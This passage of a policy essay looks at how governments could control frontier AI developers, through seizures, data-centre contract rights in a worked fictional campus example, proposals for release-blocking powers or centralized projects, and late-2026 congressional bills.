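Still, a seizure could leave the government with useful assets. An older model is good enough for some military work, where reliability matters more than the highest test scores. The weights would keep working as long as the government had chips to run them, even if every researcher left. Data centers hold their value longer than models, and jhallard thinks a new user could take over an existing one within weeks if it had the skills to run it. The government could give the computing capacity to a more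 cooperative developer instead of training models itself. It might be able to do that with an allocation order, without buying the first company.

If the government seized the whole company, it would have to pay for more than the assets it could use. A $1.75 trillion valuation depends mostly on models and customers the company does not have yet. The government would owe the owners that value as of the day it took over, and taxpayers would bear the loss if the researchers then left. Buying a data center carries much less of this risk.

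The government could also wait to see whether automation weakens the staff's bargaining power. If it does, a later seizure would be less destructive, though the company might also be more valuable by then.

Keeping the staff matters less if the government wants to stop a dangerous model or prevent its theft. It would then need control of the weights and servers, and could accept that the company might never build another frontier model. But researchers who left could still build a similar model elsewhere.

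## Working out who controls a partnership: an example with numbers

Some parties to a partnership contract can use their rights much faster than others. A negotiator can work out who would win a particular dispute in four steps:

1. List the assets, and name the company or public body that holds each one.
2. For each asset, write down everyone who can refuse an action, direct it or take the asset over.
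3. For each of those rights, find the event that triggers it, the notice period, and the court or agency that can review its use.
4. Take a likely dispute and ask who can act first, then who can hold out longer.

It is easy to overlook someone in step 2. *Tender Specifications* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, includes a useful checklist for AI gigafactory bids, because the company leading each project must be under European control. Officials trace ownership through every layer of companies, then look at special voting rights, the choice of managers, supply agreements and loans. In one example, European companies and a European citizen directly hold 80 percent of a bidder, but tracing who owns those companies shows that outsiders control 60 percent.

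### A fictional campus

Suppose a developer rents most of a one-gigawatt campus from a separate company, the operator, on land the host state owns. The project is fictional and its terms are assumed, though many resemble real ones.

The fictional campus costs $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The manufacturer Foxconn expects up to $47 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. In Epoch AI's proportions, $34 billion of the campus's cost is for computing hardware and $16 billion is for everything else. Lenders provide $30 billion, the operator's owners $14.9 billion and the host state $5.1 billion.

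The state's $5.1 billion is 15 percent of the hardware cost, and it buys 15 percent of the computing time. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) applies the same proportional rule to gigafactories. A landlord that does not negotiate for computing time may get none. According to the Department of the Air Force's *AI Data Centers FAQ*, companies that build on American air bases do not have to provide the Air Force with computing, and any deal to do so would be separate from the lease.

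Fifteen percent of a gigawatt is 150 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a large data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run, so the state's share is worth about $1.3 billion a year. But the contract has to specify whether the gigawatt means all the power entering the site or only the power for the computing equipment. If it means all the power, cooling and other losses leave about 877 megawatts for computing, at Epoch AI's ratio of 1.14 megawatts of total power to 1 megawatt of computing power. The state's share is then 132 megawatts, and it loses computing worth about $157 million a year.

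The state also owns 10 percent of the developer, a stake worth $10 billion, and a golden share that lets it veto a sale of the developer or a move of its headquarters or model weights. Public funders of EU gigafactories will have similar vetoes without holding any shares, because a change in ultimate control, a move of critical assets outside the EU or a major financial restructuring will need their approval.

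The lease follows the form of lease for Project Jupiter, a very large campus in New Mexico. Doña Ana County's *Lease Agreement* (2025) gives the tenant 30 days to fix most failures, or longer if the repair needs more time and the tenant keeps working on it. The fictional lenders have another 60 days. The chips come from abroad under export licenses, and the developer supplies a model to the host's army for $300 million a year. To keep the example simple, the host has no emergency powers or investment-screening law that it could use instead of its contracts.

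| Asset and holder | Host state's right | Notice and review | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land (host state) | End the lease or step in after a default | 30 days, then 60 for lenders; courts | Lenders |
| Buildings and chips (operator) | Run them temporarily after stepping in | As for the land | Lenders and the chip-supplying state |
| Model weights (developer) | Refuse to let them leave the country | None; courts | The developer, which can deny access |
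| The developer itself (shareholders) | Cast 10 percent of the votes; refuse a sale | None for the veto; courts | Other shareholders |
| 15 percent of computing time (host state, by contract) | Use it | 30 days if the operator fails to provide it; courts | Operator and lenders |
| Military model service (developer) | Demand any lawful use | 30 days before ending the contract; courts | The developer, through its filters |

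The next table shows who wins in four disputes. The campus is finished when each one starts, except for the halt in chip shipments, which happens when half the chips are in place.

| Event | Host's useful votes | Days before the host can act | Computing capacity at stake | Money at stake | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses a military use | None | 30 to end the contract, 90 to replace the model | None of the host's 150 MW | $74 million of the developer's revenue | Developer |
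| Foreign company bids for the developer | 10 percent, where blocking takes over a third | 0, using the golden share | The 850 MW the developer rents | $30 billion premium for shareholders | Host state |
| Chip shipments stop | None | 30, and the operator has an excuse | 500 MW, including 75 of the host's | $17 billion of undelivered hardware | Chip-supplying state |
| Operator becomes insolvent | None | At least 90 | The host's 150 MW | The host's $5.1 billion | Lenders |

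### The developer refuses a military use

The army wants to use the model to analyze citizens' location data, and its lawyers consider this lawful. The developer disagrees and blocks the work with a filter the same afternoon.

The state can send a notice of breach, but the developer has 30 days to respond and can contest the notice in court. The state's shares carry only 10 percent of the votes, which is too few to replace the board. The state also can't threaten to end the lease, because the tenant is the operator, which has done nothing wrong.

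The state can hire another developer. Suppose it takes 90 days to test and install a new model, half the time the Pentagon gave its departments to remove Claude. The state keeps its 150 megawatts throughout and might get an open model running there sooner. If it stops paying the current developer immediately, that developer loses $300 million × 90/365, or about $74 million, over the 90 days. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.7 percent of the year's revenue.

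The developer can hold out much longer than 90 days, while the army may need the analysis this week. The developer therefore prevails, even if a court later decides that the contract entitled the army to the work. A developer that earned half its revenue from the army would be in a much weaker position.

### A foreign company bids for the developer

A foreign company offers $130 billion for the developer, 30 percent more than its market value. The sale takes the form of a merger, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so opponents need more than one-third to block it.

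If all shareholders vote, the state, with 10 percent of the shares, needs allies holding just over 23.3 percent to block the merger. If holders of only 70 percent of the shares vote, just over 23.3 percent of all shares is enough to block it, so the state needs allies with just over 13.3 percent. The state could block the merger alone only if holders of fewer than 30 percent of the shares voted, because its 10 percent would then be more than a third of the votes cast.

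Such a low turnout can be legally valid. *Article L225-96 of the French Commercial code* also requires a two-thirds majority to amend a company's articles, but only a quarter of the voting shares have to take part, or a fifth at a second attempt. Still, few shareholders would ignore a $30 billion premium, so turnout would probably be higher. A European state might not even be able to block a merger with a third of the votes. An article of EU company law, *Approval by the general meeting of each of the merging companies*, lets countries allow mergers by simple majority when holders of at least half the capital take part. In such a meeting, a 10 percent stake carries at most 20 percent of the votes.

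The golden share lets the state block the bid regardless of this arithmetic. It can refuse consent on the day of the bid and faces no deadline to reconsider. Refusing costs the state its $3 billion share of the premium and costs the other shareholders $27 billion, so they will press it to consent. But the buyer's financing will probably expire while the state is still refusing, and the bid will then fail.

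The buyer could bid for the operator instead. The golden share does not cover that company, and the host copied its lease from Doña Ana County's, which does not restrict sales of shares in the tenant. The buyer would then own the buildings and chips, although the developer would keep its weights and its rental contract. The chip-supplying state might stop the purchase if its licenses require approval for a new owner, but the host would then depend on a foreign government to protect the campus.

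### The chip-supplying state halts shipments

Half the chips are running when the supplying state suspends the remaining licenses. The suspension takes effect the same day and leaves 500 megawatts of the campus's capacity unused. The undelivered hardware would have cost $17 billion.

The host's computing share falls to 15 percent of 500 megawatts, or 75 megawatts, although it has paid for 150. It can give the operator notice of the shortfall, but the operator has 30 days to respond. The operator would also have a good excuse, because contracts usually forgive failures caused by events outside a party's control. In the Doña Ana County lease, such events include embargoes and government orders.

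The empty half of the site still costs money, because it accounts for $8 billion of the $16 billion spent on buildings, power and other items. Epoch AI spreads the cost of a facility over its life at about 13 percent a year, including the cost of capital. At that rate, the empty half costs about $1 billion a year, or nearly $3 million a day, so the operator loses about $85 million before the host's notice period ends. The chip maker, by contrast, can probably sell the chips to someone else.

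The chip-supplying state therefore decides whether the campus grows. It has much less control over the 500 megawatts already running.

The host could have protected itself by asking for 15 percent of the campus or 150 megawatts, whichever was greater. It would then have 30 percent of the working half, and the developer would have 350 megawatts instead of 425. The developer would want a lower rent in return for taking that risk.

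### The operator becomes insolvent

The operator cannot pay its lenders and files for bankruptcy. Under the Doña Ana County lease, a company that files voluntarily is in default immediately, but a case brought by its creditors becomes a default only after a court order has stood for 60 days. Even with a voluntary filing, the fictional host must wait out the 30-day cure period and the lenders' extra 60 days, so it cannot step in before day 90. A bankruptcy judge could make it wait longer.

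The lenders use that time to find a buyer. Suppose the campus would sell for $24 billion if the buyer could use all of its computing. A buyer that had to reserve 15 percent of the computing for the host might pay 15 percent less, or $20.4 billion. The lenders are owed $30 billion, more than either price, so the reservation could cost them $3.6 billion. That gives them a reason to ask the judge for a sale without it.

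If local insolvency law allows such a sale and the judge agrees, the host loses its 150 megawatts. It can claim compensation for the $5.1 billion it paid, but it ranks behind the lenders, who have not recovered their own money. Its shares do not help, because they are in the developer and carry no votes in the operator.

The lenders prevail because the host signed a side agreement that promises a new lease to the operator they choose. Without that agreement, the land ought to give the host a strong position, since a buyer needs a lease. The lenders will still want to keep the developer happy, because it rents the other 85 percent of the campus and a buyer will want a paying customer.

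### Changing two terms

Suppose the developer had agreed to put a copy of the model weights on the host's reserved servers and let the army use it for a year after any dispute. The developer could no longer block the location analysis the same afternoon. It would have to ask a court for an order, and the army could keep working until the court granted one. The 90-day gap would disappear, so the host would probably prevail. However, the copy would become outdated and might still refuse some tasks.

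The other change is that the lenders agree that any buyer must honor the host's computing share, and that a public operator may step in after 10 days instead of 90. In the insolvency, the host now keeps its 150 megawatts if the judge respects the agreement, and the campus sells for $20.4 billion.

The lenders would charge for that risk. An extra quarter of a percentage point on $30 billion is $75 million a year. If the lenders stand to lose $3.6 billion in an insolvency, that charge is fair when the chance of insolvency is about 2 percent a year. For the host, the charge is about 6 percent of the annual value of the computing it protects.

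A host can also limit its loss by paying gradually. The EU plans to pay for gigafactory computing in installments over a period such as five years. On the fictional campus, five equal advance payments would be $1.02 billion each, so an early insolvency would put about a fifth as much public money at risk. But the operator would have to borrow more at the start.

Neither change affects the halt in shipments, because the chip-supplying state is not a party to the contracts.

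### Mistakes the procedure catches

Raising the host's stake from 10 to 34 percent would not change the outcome of any of the four disputes. The extra shares would cost $24 billion at the market price and give the host a blocking minority. But the golden share already stops the merger, and a blocking minority would not let the host direct the managers, bring in chips or outrank the operator's lenders.

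A veto can also make a government look more powerful than it is. Under EuroHPC JU's guidance, only rights over senior managers or the budget can establish control on their own. The fictional golden share covers neither, so the host can use it to keep the developer in the country but not to run the developer.

Lenders are easy to overlook because they have no role until something goes wrong. The Project Jupiter documents allow for up to about $125 billion in bonds, which Oracle America buys. The county is formally the landlord, but for most defaults only Oracle America can end the lease or take possession. The county can enforce certain duties itself, including payments and reporting. It may not have wanted much more power, since the arrangement exists partly to give the project tax exemptions.

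The procedure also counts unused rights, because EuroHPC JU treats the possibility of decisive influence as control even if nobody exercises it. This is sensible when assessing a foreign bidder, but a government assessing its own position should discount any right it could not use in practice.

The host's 15 percent share of computing time could mean 150 megawatts all day or the whole campus for 3.6 hours a day. Training a large model may require more chips at once than the host's share provides. At EU gigafactories, public users who need a single large block of computing capacity for such work will get it only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement.

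A government can test its rights before it needs them. It can run a job on all 150 megawatts for a day, install a second developer's model, and ask the proposed public operator to show that it has the staff, passwords and supplier contracts to run the site. It is better to discover a failure while the operator is solvent and the developer still wants the army's business.

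## How much control governments should have

People can agree on how a lease, a license or a veto works and still disagree about whether governments should have such powers over frontier models. Some want governments to have almost no special powers, while others have proposed a single state-led project to build the models.

### Ordinary law and little else

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors free markets, thinks governments should rely on taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he rejects both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and the "soft" kind, which includes equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He argues that competing firms find out which ideas work by trying them, while officials who co-own AI systems have to choose which firms and technical approaches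 to support.

The main problem with this position is that ordinary law often acts after the harm. A court can make a developer pay for a damaged power station, but no company could pay for an epidemic that its model helped someone start. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risks of misuse and of losing control over AI as high under a light-touch policy. They also doubt the policy can last, because they expect governments to intervene as AI gains strategic importance. Their ratings are judgments, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors building the capacity to halt frontier development worldwide.

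Thierer's best reply is to point to how officials use their existing powers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes him calling the June 2026 export order against Anthropic "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". But the Commerce Department issued that order under laws that Congress had not written for AI models, and officials keep those powers if Congress passes nothing new. A consistent opponent of state control would therefore have to ask Congress to narrow existing law as well as reject new bills.

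### A power to block dangerous releases

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a new statute. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 10, 2026) compares frontier models to airplanes, which regulators can keep out of service if they fail safety tests. Outside evaluators would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favoritism. OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's, but the evaluator it proposed could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

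Amodei previously supported only transparency laws because he feared early rules would miss the real dangers. He still takes that problem seriously. Anthropic found with its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can direct most effort to things that hardly matter.

Critics suspect that the plan would protect Anthropic from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this kind of accusation on the day the essay appeared.

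The proposed thresholds address part of the charge. The rules in Anthropic (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university or a small start-up would be exempt. But a careful agency would have to be stricter with a large company that publishes its model weights, because nobody can recall them after release. This would help closed developers, though it does not prove a bad motive, since the disadvantage comes from the nature of open models.

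Government control over releases may also come too late. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. Anthropic's framework would require companies to report on substantially riskier internal models, but its main remedies concern "deployment". The paper reviews more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and finds that most could be read to cover internal use. Legislators who want to cover internal use should include it explicitly in the definition of deployment.

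### A project shared among allies

Another proposal would have governments help build the models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost and those that contribute more get better access. As a pilot, the partners would order the next generation of chips in advance and train one model. If the project went well, chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership for a specified period, which would keep other developers from building frontier models.

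Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five of them: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. He reasons that one leader could not easily plan a surprise move against a rival state if allies and investors had to know about it. He also thinks governments could protect model weights better than companies, which in 2024 could not reliably keep out organized criminals, let alone hostile states.

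His argument about cost has held up less well. He expected a leading training run in 2030 to need a 5-gigawatt data center and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which he thought almost no company could afford. OpenAI and its partners are now planning a campus of more than 5 gigawatts at Portsmouth, Ohio. If private investors will pay, governments have less reason to pool their money, though the arguments about security and legitimacy remain.

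The allies would also have reason to distrust the United States. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions, while the others could object or leave. In a memorandum on June 5, 2026, the president told national security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later, as Just Security points out, the export order made Anthropic cut off allied governments. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight".

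Belfield answers that the allies have leverage too, because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the chips. However, he concedes that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defense, so a threat to leave might not be credible. That threat would be even weaker after they had paid for data centers on American soil. Under one option in his plan, licensed bodies in each member country could hold copies of the weights. This would protect the allies better, but it would also create more places from which someone could steal the weights.

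### A centralized American project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven ways to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether to centralize. She notes that the government might not have to buy any company, since it might instead use the Defense Production Act to take up so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

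Her most important safeguard is a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block the training of a new model or an expansion of what a system may do. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US intelligence alert system. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

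The remaining safeguards are:

- internal auditors, and a risk team separate from the people managing the risks
- a group that follows rival countries and plans for crises, including an attempt to seize power from inside the project
- research on how to verify an international agreement to limit AI
- limits on how much of the project's research AI systems may do themselves

Supporters of centralization share Belfield's argument about security, and a single project would also end the race between American developers. But it would concentrate enormous power in the executive branch. Barnett and Scher rate a national project as low risk for misuse by outsiders but high risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule.

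The proposed board is the best answer to the fear of concentrated power, but its independence would depend on who could appoint and dismiss its members. Voters would also find it harder to hold anyone to account for a secret program. Belfield recounts that officials in the original Manhattan Project hid a fund from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president.

Congress can repeal a power to block releases if it works badly, which is a practical advantage over either joint project. Once a government has merged the leading developers, it cannot easily recreate the competition between them.

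### The forecast of "soft nationalization"

A 2024 forecast predicted that the US government would gradually gain control over AI developers by combining many policy tools, and would nationalize them outright only as a last resort. It called this "soft nationalization", using the phrase more broadly than Thierer did, and rejected the idea of a new Manhattan Project. Its 13 groups of tools ranged from ordinary regulation to near-total control.

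The central prediction has held so far. The US government has used export controls, contract terms and early access to models, and has discussed buying shares, but it has not taken over a developer. Some of the listed tools have appeared in recognizable form, including a list of approved customers, which the Commerce Department drew up for Mythos 5.

However, control has not grown steadily. President Trump rescinded Biden's testing requirement, and the Commerce Department dropped its export control on model weights. Just Security quotes the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who described the administration's policy as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement". Her description fits the record better than gradual escalation does. The Pentagon also expelled a leading supplier, whereas the tools in the forecast for government projects involved progressively closer cooperation.

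The forecast also assumed that Washington would avoid holding back American AI unless China accepted limits too. The June order seems to contradict this, since it took two of the best American models off the market while Chinese ones stayed available. But the forecast was mainly about research and development, and it allowed exceptions for technologies with great risk and little advantage, so the order is arguably consistent with it.

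The forecast's flexibility is its main weakness. It gave no dates or probabilities and did not predict which tool would come first. Almost any new rule would have counted as support, and even a full takeover would not have refuted it. It was useful mainly as an alternative to the Manhattan Project prediction. A forecast that Congress would, by the end of 2026, create a power to block releases would have been easier to test, and as of early December it would have been on course to fail.

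### Restraining the government's power

Anyone who gives the government the power to stop a model also has to decide how to prevent misuse of that power. The table compares five safeguards, some from proposals and some from existing law.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Where it appears | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Favoritism between companies | Anthropic's framework | Developers may train models to pass the tests |
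| Written reasons | Orders that nobody can check | Supply-chain-risk laws | Officials may write very little |
| Time limits | Emergency orders that never end | Anthropic's framework | Officials can issue another order |
| Court review | Orders that exceed the law | Anthropic's framework | Judges may defer on national security |
| Reports to Congress | Secret use of a power | Supply-chain-risk laws | A committee may lack the votes to respond |

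Who has to go to court matters a great deal. Under current export law, a company that receives a letter must obey it and then decide whether to sue. One option in Anthropic's framework would instead require the agency to sue before blocking a model. In an emergency, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. With a 14-day limit, the June 12 order would have lapsed on June 26, four days before the department withdrew it, unless a court had upheld it.

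Anthropic also suggests that the agency should act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the danger. This would make favoritism harder, but it could leave the agency unable to act if a qualified evaluator missed a danger that officials had found. A possible compromise is to let the agency act on its own evidence for a short time, provided it gives written reasons and a judge reviews them quickly.

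These safeguards cover only how a government stops a model. To limit how it uses one, Amodei also wants to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for AI surveillance. He adds that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

### Bills in late 2026

In June, Axios reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By early December, several proposals in Congress included a power to stop a model.

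| Proposal | Named sponsors | Who would test models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government staff inside companies | The commerce secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organizations | The government could block dangerous models |
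| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Unclear | Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
| Senate draft from September | Unclear | Unclear | The government could block unsafe models |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest licensing proposal. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act stronger overall. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft covers models that companies use only internally, so it would fill the gap that Stix and her co-authors identified. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing center limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

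None of these bills would nationalize a developer, though Senator Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake comes closest. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would add an emergency power. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and preserve the records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

How a law defines catastrophic risk could matter as much as the powers it grants. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined it as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). A model that helped with 100 separate attacks, each causing $20 million in damage, would not meet that definition, even though the damage would total $2 billion. An earlier draft,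 the Great American AI Act, did not require the harm to come from a single incident, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

Congress also has to decide whether states can set stricter rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state law on three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters supported it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". The September draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But the December versions of SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of the revised one.

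Bills still pending in early January 2027 will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER would all place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter to Anthropic. Hashim and colleagues report that under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Unless the final text brings the safety standards forward, the secretary could stop models for much of that time without published standards to judge them by, as in June.
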